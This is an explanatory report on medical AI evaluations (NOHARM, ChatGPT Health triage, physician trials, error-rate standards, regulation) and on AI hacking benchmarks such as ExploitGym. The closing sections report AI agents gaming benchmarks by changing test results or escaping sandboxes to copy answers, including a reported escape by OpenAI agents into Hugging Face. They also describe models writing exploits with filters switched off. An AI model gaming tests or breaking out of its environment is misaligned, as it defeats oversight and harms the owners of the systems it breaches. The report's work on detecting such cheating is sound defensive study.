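The four clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error in the July version. In a company announcement, *Independent benchmark* (2026), AMBOSS claims first place for its search tool LiSA, with severe errors in 2.9% of cases and an F1 of 86.15%. The 2.9% matches the lowest rate in the paper, but Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in severe errors among the four tools, so the result does not establish that LiSA is safer than the other three. Two weeks earlier, Doximity, which makes another of the four, had presented the same study as its own success in a company post, *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* (Mullie, 2026).

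The clinical tools' lead as a group is better established, because it held under every set of instructions the researchers tried. It seems to conflict with the *Nature Medicine* study, in which general-purpose models outperformed OpenEvidence, one of the four clinical tools in NOHARM. But the tasks differ, and NOHARM rewards a complete plan for the patient. The instructions that helped general-purpose models give complete answers made the clinical tools worse, which suggests that the tools' makers had already tuned them to give such answers.

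A doctor who uses one of these products may also get worse answers than the published scores imply. The researchers ran the main tests through a direct connection to each system's software. When they entered about a tenth of the benchmark into the products by hand, the results were worse wherever they could compare the two methods. The manual tests were slightly earlier, so later updates may explain some of the gap.

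Developers can submit new systems to ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, which tests them automatically. A public ranking gives companies a reason to train on the benchmark, so the team published some cases and kept the others private. To test whether this would reveal cheating, they let one model memorise the public cases and gave another the answers in its input. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the other systems in the study showed this pattern.

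### Physicians with and without AI

Recommending nothing is a weak baseline, because a primary care doctor waiting for a specialist's reply rarely does nothing. The December version therefore compared the models with ten internists on 30 of the cases, and the best models scored higher on Safety than the internists. Ten internists are too few to represent the profession, and the comparison did not show what happens when a doctor uses the AI.

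The July version reports a randomised trial with 101 qualified generalist physicians in the United States. Each wrote management plans for six cases. For two cases they could use the internet and medical reference works but no AI. For another two they also had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for the other two they could use anything they liked. Because every physician worked under all three conditions, differences in skill between physicians largely cancel out. The researchers scored the 606 plans with the same lists and graders they had used for the AI systems' answers.

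Physicians did better when they had access to AI, whether it was GPT-5.4 or tools of their choice. The gains were modest, partly because some physicians never used the AI. The gap between those who used it and those who didn't was larger, but physicians chose whether to use it, so their skill or the difficulty of the case may explain some of that gap. Most users sent a single message, and sending more was not associated with a better plan.

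Even with AI help, the physicians scored below leading models working alone. GPT-5.4 often suggested valuable actions that the physicians left out of their plans, and the physicians also included valuable actions that the model had missed. Wu and colleagues calculate that adding the omitted good suggestions to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either the physicians or the AI achieved. This is a best case, because the calculation adds only suggestions that the experts had already approved, while a physician at work has to distinguish the good suggestions from the bad.

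As on HealthBench, the scoring may disadvantage physicians who write briefly, because the grader can count a step as omitted when the plan only implies it. This weakens the trial's evidence that the models have better clinical judgement than physicians. The evidence that AI access improved the physicians' written plans is stronger, because the same physicians worked with and without AI.

### How far the count carries

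The experts judged what could happen if a doctor carried out the advice exactly as written and did nothing else. The study did not follow patients, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading its results as rates of harm in real care. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, states that most of the recent comparisons of physicians and AI likewise rely on written cases and do not establish safety with real patients.

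The gap between potential and actual harm is probably widest for omissions, which make up most of the errors counted. If an answer leaves out a test that the doctor had already planned to order, the omission doesn't harm the patient. Dangerous advice to do something also causes harm only if the doctor accepts it, but it can make a sound plan worse. Omissions matter most when a doctor relies on the AI to complete the plan or when no doctor is involved.

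Like HealthBench's rubrics, NOHARM does not count dangerous advice that nobody listed. Its list began with suggestions from eight language models, so a newer model might not lose points for a harmful suggestion that none of the eight made.

The cases also cover a narrow part of medicine. They all come from one academic medical centre, although the researchers tried to have specialists from different institutions rate each case. Most are puzzling but non-urgent outpatient problems, so the error rates may not apply to hospital wards or routine visits. Each specialty has the same number of cases, regardless of how often doctors consult it.

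One hundred cases are also too few to establish a very low error rate. The altered versions help less than their number suggests, because a model that goes wrong on one version of a case tends to go wrong on the others. Statisticians express this similarity as an intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if results within a case are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For N tasks in groups of m, the equivalent number of independent cases is

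N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Wu and colleagues estimate ρ, the correlation between results within a group, at between 0.5 and 0.85. The benchmark's 1,100 tasks, in groups of 11, therefore provide only as much information as 116 to 183 independent cases. With so few cases, a measured rate of 2.9% is compatible with a true rate as high as 6% to 8%. A larger set would be expensive to build. Under the rule of three, ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 requires 3,000 error-free cases. At NOHARM's 127 ratings per case, physicians would have to supply about 380,000 ratings.

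## ChatGPT Health and when errors are rare enough for patients

NOHARM scores advice given to doctors, who can ignore it if it is wrong, but a person who asks a chatbot about chest tightness at night often has nobody to check the reply. On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a section of ChatGPT for health questions. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, began testing how well it handled triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Nature Medicine* as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

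### Thirty cases and 960 replies

The researchers wrote 30 cases, ranging from a sore throat to a severe complication of diabetes, in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, while the other added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. They sent the chatbot 16 variations of each of the 60 texts, changing the patient's race and gender, with or without an obstacle to care, such as a lack of insurance, and with or without a remark that might sway the answer, such as a comment playing down the symptoms. The prompt told the chatbot to pick one of four levels of urgency, even if it would normally ask a question first.

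Three physicians used published guidelines to set the correct level for each text. For half the texts, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The main results come from the other half, where only one level was correct.

| Correct advice | Cases | Replies | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
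| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health overrated the urgency of 65% of cases in which the patient could safely stay at home. Some press reports give the error rate as 35%, which is the share of correct replies. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that the chatbot sent none of these patients to an emergency department, so the errors led to needless appointments. Most of the excess caution came from missing information. The chatbot overrated the urgency of 95% of the home cases when it had only the symptoms, and 34% when it also had test results.

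### What lies behind the 52%

The most widely reported result was that ChatGPT Health underrated 52% of emergencies. That figure comes from 64 replies about two illnesses, 33 of which underrated the emergency. Of these errors, 28 concerned an asthma attack and five concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. In the asthma case, the patient had wheezed for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. The chatbot identified warning signs, but it usually advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

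One of the journal's reviewers objected that two illnesses were too few for such a prominent claim. In response, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and all 128 of the chatbot's replies were correct. Adding those to the original 64 lowers the error rate from 52% to 17%. Without the asthma case, it would be 3% (5 of 160). The researchers ran the extra cases more than two weeks after the others, so OpenAI may have changed the model in between, but the choice of illnesses clearly has a large effect on the error rate.

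The same reviewer pointed out that the 960 tests were not really separate, because most of the variations hardly affected the chatbot's answers. In borderline cases, however, a remark that might sway the judgement made replies more likely to change the level of urgency, with the share that did so rising from 3% to 13%. About half of those changes were towards less urgent care. Race and gender had no statistically significant effect, although there were too few errors to rule out a harmful bias.

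The study also checked whether a banner with a crisis line appeared when users described suicidal thoughts. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), senior author Girish Nadkarni describes the alerts as inverted relative to clinical risk. The study's table only weakly supports that description. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 replies (17%) in the three highest-risk cases and in 25 of 128 (20%) in the four others. Nearly all of these appearances came from two cases, and in one of them the banner appeared every time when laboratory results were left out and never when they were included. The banner was therefore erratic, a serious fault in a safeguard even if it did not systematically favour lower-risk patients.

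### Letters, sentences and conversations

OpenAI told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argued that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access at the time. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that making a chatbot answer with a letter hides the hedged advice it might otherwise give. But they argue that real patients describe their symptoms less clearly than the researchers did, so the error rate in ordinary use would probably be no lower.

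Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested both arguments in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the 60 original texts, without the added remarks and obstacles, to six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could not include ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in Australia. With the original prompt, the six models chose an acceptable level 81.8% of the time, compared with 80.0% for ChatGPT Health on the same texts.

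On the four emergency texts, the newer models gave advice that was not urgent enough in 17% of replies. The researchers then rewrote the texts in a patient's words without changing the facts. The error rate on the rewritten messages was 21% when the models answered with a single letter and 50% when they answered in ordinary prose.

Two AI graders assigned each prose answer to a level. Every emergency answer that they marked as too low recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and many of these told the patient to be seen that day and to go to the emergency department if some condition applied. For example, the advice for suspected ketoacidosis was to check glucose and ketones at once, and to go to hospital if they were high or the patient couldn't measure them. As instructed, the graders scored the main recommendation and ignored such conditions. The models may also have given different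 advice in the two formats, so grading may not explain the whole gap.

The physician who checked a sample of the graders' work rated 20 of 23 answers as safe. She also doubted that immediate emergency care was the only defensible advice for the asthma patient, but Ramaswamy and colleagues cite guidelines under which the patient's test results indicate impending respiratory failure. This disagreement matters more than any question of format because asthma produced 28 of the original 33 errors. One physician's opinion can't overturn a label on which three others agreed, but it does make 52% a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in emergencies.

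In an earlier version of the same paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues claimed that natural conversation restores the models' performance. They withdrew that claim after the larger test and now call for tests in which the model can ask questions and receive scripted answers.

Longer conversations do not necessarily make advice safer. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests with simulated users of three health chatbots, in South Africa, Kenya and India. The chatbots correctly identified emergencies but then backed down from their advice over several turns. A test with one message and one answer cannot detect this failure, and satisfaction ratings might reward it, since a user who does not want to go to hospital may be pleased to be told they can wait. The developers corrected the faults before release or, where a chatbot was already in use, before expanding it.

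OpenAI has since changed its models. In January, the Mount Sinai team recorded that ChatGPT Health was running on a small version of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May, does much better than GPT-5.3 Instant on the company's health evaluations. OpenAI opened the health section to users across the United States on 23 July (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Neither the January results nor OpenAI's own scores can establish how safe the current product is.

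### Tests with people

Written cases leave out the user, who decides what to mention and whether to follow the advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) at Oxford gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom medical scenarios to work through at home. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what kind of care to seek. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

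When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right kind of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Users often left out important details and did not always take up a correct suggestion. The models date from 2024, and OpenAI has argued that it has since corrected some of the problems, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). A better model can ask for missing details, but only another trial with people can show whether users provide them. Simulated patients did not predict the failures in the Oxford trial, which is also a reason for caution about *SIM-UT*.

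A study in *Science* by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) reports more favourable results for the models. It compared a model from OpenAI's o1 series with two experienced physicians, using the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. At triage, when the records contained the least information, the model gave the correct diagnosis or one very close to it for about 67% of patients, compared with 50% and 55% for the physicians. Other physicians judged the answers without knowing who had written them.

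Real records contain gaps and irrelevant details that an exam writer might remove, so this study is better evidence about hospital work than an exam is. However, it measured diagnosis, not whether the patient should go to hospital. All 76 patients had already come to an emergency department, where staff had recorded their symptoms and measurements. The lead over the better physician was about nine patients. The physicians also worked only from the text, and at a bedside they would have seen how ill the patient looked.

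In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji*, Ranji discusses the Oxford and Mount Sinai studies and concludes that human clinicians are still better at real triage. He may be right, but neither study had clinicians work through the cases for comparison.

The largest of these studies took place at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues compared clinicians with and without an assistant built on GPT-4o across 39,849 patient visits. The assistant read the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for a possible serious problem. The clinician could ignore the signal. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the assistant.

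Those are relative reductions, so 16% fewer errors means 84 for every 100 that clinicians would otherwise have made. The reviewers relied on written notes, and an assistant that prompts clinicians to write more can make care look better than it was. Patients' reports of their recovery did not differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI also took part in the study. Still, Penda could observe what no benchmark measures, such as whether busy clinicians responded to a warning. Many did not at first, and the assistant became more useful after the clinics trained and encouraged staff to act on red signals.

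### Four standards for an acceptable error rate

None of these studies gives an error rate that is low enough for every purpose. How low the rate must be depends on what the system replaces and how its mistakes affect patients. Four standards are in common use, and the same system can meet one and fail another.

A natural standard is that the system should be no worse than a physician. This protects patients from a cheaper but poorer service, and physicians already work under rules that assume some error. But the standard depends on which physician is used for comparison. In the *Science* study, a system that was right 52% of the time would have been more accurate than one of the two physicians and less accurate than the other. Even at equal error rates, the mistakes may have different patterns. Physicians make many different mistakes, while one model can give the same wrong advice to every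 patient with a certain kind of asthma attack. A repeated fault like this is more dangerous until someone notices it, but it is then easier to correct.

A lower bar is to require better care than the patient would otherwise get. For someone who cannot reach a doctor, the alternative may be a search engine or nothing. NOHARM's baseline of recommending nothing follows this idea. The Oxford trial applied the standard more realistically by comparing chatbot users with people who relied on their usual sources. The chatbot users did no better, so the chatbots failed. This standard risks excusing poor care wherever care is already poor. The alternative can also change. If a clinic closes its telephone line because patients have a chatbot, it removes the service that the chatbot should be compared with.

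A regulator could set an absolute ceiling on severe errors, such as one dangerous reply per 1,000 users, without having to settle what those users would do otherwise. The rule is easy to understand, and it prevents a developer from justifying a few deaths by pointing to many small conveniences. But it can keep a system from people who would be in greater danger without it. It also tempts developers to make the system send everyone to hospital, which would prevent missed emergencies but fill emergency departments with people who don't need to be there.

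Weighing total benefit against total harm takes account of both kinds of error, but someone has to decide how many needless hospital visits are as bad as one missed emergency, and people will disagree about that. Some patients benefit and others are harmed, so a net benefit does not by itself make the arrangement fair.

### One chatbot, four verdicts

Suppose 10,000 people with new symptoms want to know whether they need emergency care, and 200 of them do. The following invented figures compare a chatbot with a physician on the phone and with people who decide on their own.

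| | Emergencies missed, of 200 | Needless emergency visits, of 9,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Physician on the telephone | 10 | 980 |
| Chatbot | 30 | 1,960 |
| Deciding alone | 80 | 980 |

The chatbot fails the first standard because it misses three times as many emergencies as the physician. It passes the second if its users would otherwise decide alone, because 50 more people with an emergency go to hospital. It fails a ceiling of one missed emergency per 1,000 users, because it misses 30 and the ceiling allows only ten. But withdrawing the chatbot to enforce that ceiling would raise missed emergencies from 30 to 80 if users then decided alone.

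The chatbot prevents 50 missed emergencies but causes 980 extra visits, or about 20 for each missed emergency it prevents. Its benefit therefore outweighs its harm if missing an emergency is more than about 20 times as bad as a needless visit. That seems easy to accept for meningitis, but less so if the hospital is so crowded that extra visitors delay treatment for the seriously ill.

The second verdict depends on who uses the chatbot. Let s be the share of users who would otherwise have telephoned the physician, and assume that emergencies are equally common among them. Without the chatbot, the number of missed emergencies would be

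10s + 80(1 − s) = 80 − 70s.

This equals the chatbot's 30 when s is 5/7, or about 71%. The chatbot reduces the number of missed emergencies when s is lower than that and increases it when s is higher. The same product, with the same benchmark score, could therefore help in a district with few doctors and do harm in one where most people can reach a doctor.

Having a clinician review the replies also changes the result. If the reviewer catches a share c of the chatbot's 30 missed emergencies, 30(1 − c) remain. Catching two thirds leaves 10, which matches the physician. If the reviewer has come to trust the chatbot and catches only half, 15 emergencies go unnoticed, and the chatbot and reviewer together fail the first standard even though a qualified person approved every reply. Reviewers can also leave out valuable suggestions from the AI, as physicians did in the NOHARM trial. A hospital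 should therefore measure the reviewer and the system together, as the Penda study did.

Errors differ in how much harm they do and how long people have to notice them. A clumsy explanation of a normal cholesterol result can be corrected at the next appointment, but wrong advice about a stroke has to be corrected much sooner, because treatment has to begin within hours. A developer could therefore reasonably release a system to explain normal cholesterol results with an error rate that would be unacceptable for stroke advice.

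The best test of a chatbot that patients use alone compares its benefits and harms with those of the care they would actually get without it. Severe errors above a set limit should be a reason to stop and investigate. The Mount Sinai study cannot show whether ChatGPT Health passes this test, because it had no comparison group and used cases chosen to stress the system. It did find that the system has trouble with emergencies that are still developing, a specific weakness that a developer can fix and others can retest.

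### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses more than one of these standards. A manufacturer whose device resembles one already on the market usually has to show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. For a new kind of device, the agency weighs probable benefits against probable risks.

Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can review the reasons for a recommendation themselves. The exemption does not cover software that gives such advice to patients. The FDA relaxed its approach to products for professionals in its revised guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026). It said it did not intend to enforce the device rules against certain software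 that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the professional can still check the reasoning.

Products for the public can stay outside the medical device rules by offering only general information. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", but Nadkarni told Healthcare Brew that people will realistically use it that way anyway. It is hard to give information without triaging when a user asks whether to go to hospital. When the FDA's outside advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, the agency had not authorised any generative AI device for that purpose.

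The agency has allowed other kinds of AI to work without a clinician interpreting the results. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. Before their trial, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) set a requirement that the system detect at least 85% of patients with the disease, and it detected 87%. Missing about one patient in eight would be alarming in an emergency department, but it is less alarming for this disease because it usually develops slowly, a later examination can find what the first missed, and many people with diabetes never get the recommended eye examination.

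Utah has gone further with a conversational system. In January 2026 it announced a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI can renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The pilot was set up under a programme that suspends some state rules so that companies can test AI under supervision. It covered about 190 common medicines and excluded controlled painkillers and drugs for attention deficit disorder. Physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could issue later ones by itself.

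Renewing a prescription is less risky than triage, because a clinician has already chosen the medicine and the patient has usually tolerated it. Without a renewal, the patient may have a gap in treatment, which is dangerous with some heart drugs. But even a routine renewal can be wrong if the patient's kidneys have deteriorated or another doctor has added a drug that interacts with the first. Doctronic told the state that its system's treatment plans had matched physicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but urgent care is a different task from renewal. The review of early renewals is more relevant evidence, but limited. Even if 250 renewals contained no serious error, the true rate could still be about 1.2%, or one patient in 80.

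## ExploitGym and the step from software flaw to working attack

An attacker can tolerate far more failures than a prescription service can. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that AI agents make each failure cheaper. Since 2024, researchers have moved tests of hacking ability from puzzles towards real software.

### From puzzles to real flaws

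Cybench dates from 2024 and has 40 capture-the-flag challenges. Most such puzzles involve a small program with a deliberate weakness, while real software may run to millions of lines. In February 2026 Zhuo and colleagues listed 55% as the best result on Cybench. Newer models probably score well above that. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that many of the benchmarks people first used to compare the leading models of spring 2026 were close to saturation.

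CyberGym, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released in 2025, uses 1,507 flaws that developers had already repaired in 188 real software projects. For each flaw, the agent has to write an input, known as a proof of concept, that triggers it. When the benchmark appeared, GPT-5 succeeded on 22% of the flaws. A year later, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, and a version of it for authorised security work scored 85.6%.

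Triggering a flaw often only crashes the program. An exploit uses the flaw to take control, which is much harder. In *CyberBinGym* (2026), where agents saw only the compiled software before and after a security update, the best agent triggered 88% of the flaws but turned only 20% into working exploits. A high CyberGym score therefore does not show that a model can carry out an attack.

### What an agent has to do in ExploitGym

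*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a benchmark for this harder step. Academic co-authors designed it, while co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design and helped with access to models. Its 898 tasks use real flaws that developers had already fixed in newer versions of the software. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs such as video and encryption software, 185 in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

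The agent starts with a known flaw. It receives the source code, a description of the flaw, an input that triggers it and a running copy of the software that it can attack and reset. The researchers normally withhold the developers' fix, which would show where the mistake lies. They can also switch standard defences on or off. Some make it hard to predict where a program keeps its data in memory, and others detect tampering or confine the damage to one part of the program.

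Each target contains a flag generated when the test begins, so a model cannot recall it from its training data. The agent can read the flag only by making the target run code with privileges the agent should not have.

A correct flag shows that the agent broke in, but not how. Old software often has several flaws, and the agent may have used an easier one or copied a published exploit. A second AI agent therefore reads the full record of the attempt and judges whether the attack used the intended flaw. The attempt counts as a success only if it passes both checks.

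Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human experts on 58 attempts. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. Both times the Claude judge was wrong, it had given credit for an attack on a different flaw. In the main experiment, human reviewers settled disagreements between the judges, but the Claude judge alone scored the runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic carried out. If it made the same mistake at the same rate there (2 in 28), it credited Mythos Preview with about five extra successes, too few to change the ranking.

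### Results within two hours

Each model had one attempt per task, a two-hour limit and no defences to overcome. OpenAI and Anthropic allowed the researchers to use their models without the filters that normally block hacking requests. The researchers then reran the successful tasks with standard defences on, and the last column shows how many still succeeded.

| Model | Flags captured | Successes with the intended flaw | Success rate | Successes with defences on |
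|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 17.5% | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 13.4% | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 6.0% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 1.7% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 1.3% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0.8% | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0.4% | 0 |

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were nearly level when attacks through any flaw counted, with flags on 25% and 23% of tasks. This count reflects the aims of an attacker, who can use any flaw to get in. The stricter count, which includes only attacks through the given flaw, suits a defender who needs to know how serious that flaw is. Wang and colleagues read the records of attacks that had used another flaw and found that the agent had usually come across a more useful one nearby. In a few cases it had decided that the given flaw was useless and searched the software for a new one. The stricter count does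 not measure this ability to find other flaws, which an attacker would value.

The highest possible success rate is also unknown, because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit and nobody has a complete solution for every task. All the models together, including some longer runs, succeeded on 239 tasks, or 27%, so at least that many are possible. The kernel tasks were the hardest. GPT-5.5 solved 22 of them and Mythos Preview solved 12, although Mythos Preview solved more tasks overall. No other model solved more than one kernel task.

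Prices help to show what a low success rate means for an attacker. The average cost of one success is

cost per success = average cost per attempt / success rate.

GPT-5.5 cost about $34.55 per attempt, or about $259 per success, counting failed attempts. A real attack would usually cost more, since the attacker may have to find the flaw first and get past the defences. But someone who can sell access to a company's network for thousands of dollars could afford many failures at this price.

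### Why a newer model scored lower

Claude Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 but had fewer than half as many successes. Its records show that it frequently gave up early because it had judged the flaw impossible to exploit. It spent an average of 14 minutes on a task, while Opus 4.6 spent 67. Wang and colleagues also used different settings for the two models, running Opus 4.6 at the highest level of reasoning effort and Opus 4.7 one level lower because they had often seen Opus 4.7 stop early.

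The score of 7 therefore does not show that Opus 4.7 was worse at writing exploits. It may have been less able to see how a flaw could be used, or it may have stopped too soon on tasks it could have solved. A tester could separate these explanations by rerunning tasks that other models had solved and telling Opus 4.7 that an exploit exists. If its score rose sharply, stopping too soon would explain much of the gap.

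Stopping early also saves money. Opus 4.7 cost $3.40 per attempt and about $436 per success, compared with $21.76 and about $1,300 for Opus 4.6. An attacker with a fixed budget might have achieved more successes with Opus 4.7, despite its lower score.

Giving up too soon is also dangerous for a defender, who could wrongly judge a flaw harmless and leave it unrepaired. *VEX-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) tested this judgement on 75 cases in which a project used a component with a known flaw. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 80% on F1, the same combination of precision and recall that NOHARM uses, when deciding whether the flaw put the project at risk. The models did worse when they also had to give the correct reason.

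Refusals can also lower a score. Switching off a company's filters does not remove the model's training to refuse, and GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks for safety reasons, while GLM-5.1 declined 23. If GPT-5.4 had solved all 36, its success rate would have been 10% instead of 6%, so refusals cannot explain why it trailed GPT-5.5. Reports of hacking tests should count refusals and early exits separately from attempts that failed after a serious effort, because new instructions can remove refusals and early exits without making the model more skilled.

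With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit. The filters blocked 88% of attempts before the agent used any tools, and the rest never got past initial exploration. But the researchers used ordinary prompts, whereas a determined attacker would try to disguise the requests.

### Defences and more time

The standard defences stopped most of the attacks. With them on, 29% of Mythos Preview's successful attacks still worked, as did 18% of GPT-5.5's, which amounts to 5.0% and 2.3% of the whole benchmark. In one case, GPT-5.4 had built a complete exploit from an input that caused only a harmless error in the normal version of V8, but the exploit no longer worked with the defences back on.

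These figures probably understate what the models can do against defended software, because the researchers reran only the tasks that each model had already solved without defences. They still show that defences designed against human attackers also hinder AI agents, some more than others. On V8, Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 38 successes to 27 without defences and by 17 to 3 with them.

A second benchmark showed a similarly wide gap. *ExploitBench* (2026) also uses flaws in V8, but it awards points for intermediate steps, such as getting past one of the standard defences, while ExploitGym records only success or failure. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, Mythos Preview reached full control on 21 of 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two, both with occasional human hints. The Mythos runs cost about twelve times as much, so spending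 more on GPT-5.5 might have narrowed the gap. David Brumley, who worked on ExploitBench, told Infosecurity Magazine (*Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits*, 2026) that results on a browser might not carry over to flaws in web applications.

Stronger models benefit more from extra time. Given six hours per task, Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes in the first half hour and then made almost no progress, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes long after two hours. A short time limit therefore gives a fairly accurate measure of Opus 4.6 but underrates Mythos Preview.

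Later scores are much higher. Progress since May has clearly been fast, but its exact speed can't be calculated because testers obtained the scores under different conditions. Machine Heart gives GPT-5.5 a score of 25.95% on ExploitGym, nearly twice the 13.4% in the paper, and gives that model's specialised security version 39.5%. Part of the difference may come from the time limit. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) mentions both two-hour and six-hour limits, and says the company ran the test on a faster internal service and converted the times to match its public one. More reasoning also raised the scores of all three GPT-5.6 models. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the launch of that model, puts its score at 42.4%.

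### How security tests mislead

Tests of hacking ability are unusual in that the skill they measure can be used to cheat on them. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical benchmark in which agents look for flaws in programs inside a sealed environment. The computer running the environment also stores the answers, so an agent that breaks out can copy them and get full marks without examining any of the programs. This may be easier than finding the flaws if the programs are well made and the test environment is not.

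Agents have found such shortcuts in practice. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite an audit in which agents got near-perfect scores on well-known benchmarks without solving the tasks, for instance by changing the test results. ExploitGym limits Internet access and has a judge to catch many shortcuts, but neither measure makes a test environment secure. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) recounts that OpenAI was running the benchmark in July 2026 when its agents escaped the test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

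A score obtained this way does not accurately measure the intended task, but the shortcut itself may show considerable hacking skill. Testers who discard such a run can therefore underrate the model, and they learn more if they record the escape as a separate result.

To detect cheating, Abdelnabi and colleagues propose hiding random values in places where an honest solver has no reason to look. If one of these values turns up in an agent's work, the score is not valid. They also suggest spending a set amount, say $10,000, on having an agent deliberately try to cheat. If it fails to break the test, the testers could treat the environment as secure enough. They would have to repeat the exercise for each new generation of models, since a stronger model might succeed where the first one failed.

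Security benchmarks also become outdated faster than most, because developers' fixes and researchers' explanations of the flaws end up in the training data of later models. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but, according to noze, only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Memorization may explain part of that gap, and the newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit.

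A more direct check is to compare a model's scores on flaws that became public before and after its training data ends. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) did this on a test of finding and repairing flaws. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about the same on both groups (19.4% and 18.8%). GPT-5.2-Codex scored 21.7% on the older flaws and 13.0% on the newer ones. That difference was not statistically significant, but it is too large to rule out an effect of memory.

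Fresh tasks reduce the problem. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people's purchases change. They would keep some tasks fixed, to compare models over the years, and regularly replace others. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI built an internal test from recently disclosed flaws because public benchmarks may be contaminated. During that test, Astra also used two previously unknown flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra did better than its predecessor, but most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved. Tests like these are harder to repeat because the targets change and flaws stop being new once found.

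Finally, results vary between runs because a different early step may lead an agent to take a different approach. ExploitGym's main results come from one attempt per task, so they cannot show which successes an agent could repeat. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend doing several runs and reporting the worst results and the spread as well as the average.

### Finding flaws in order to repair them

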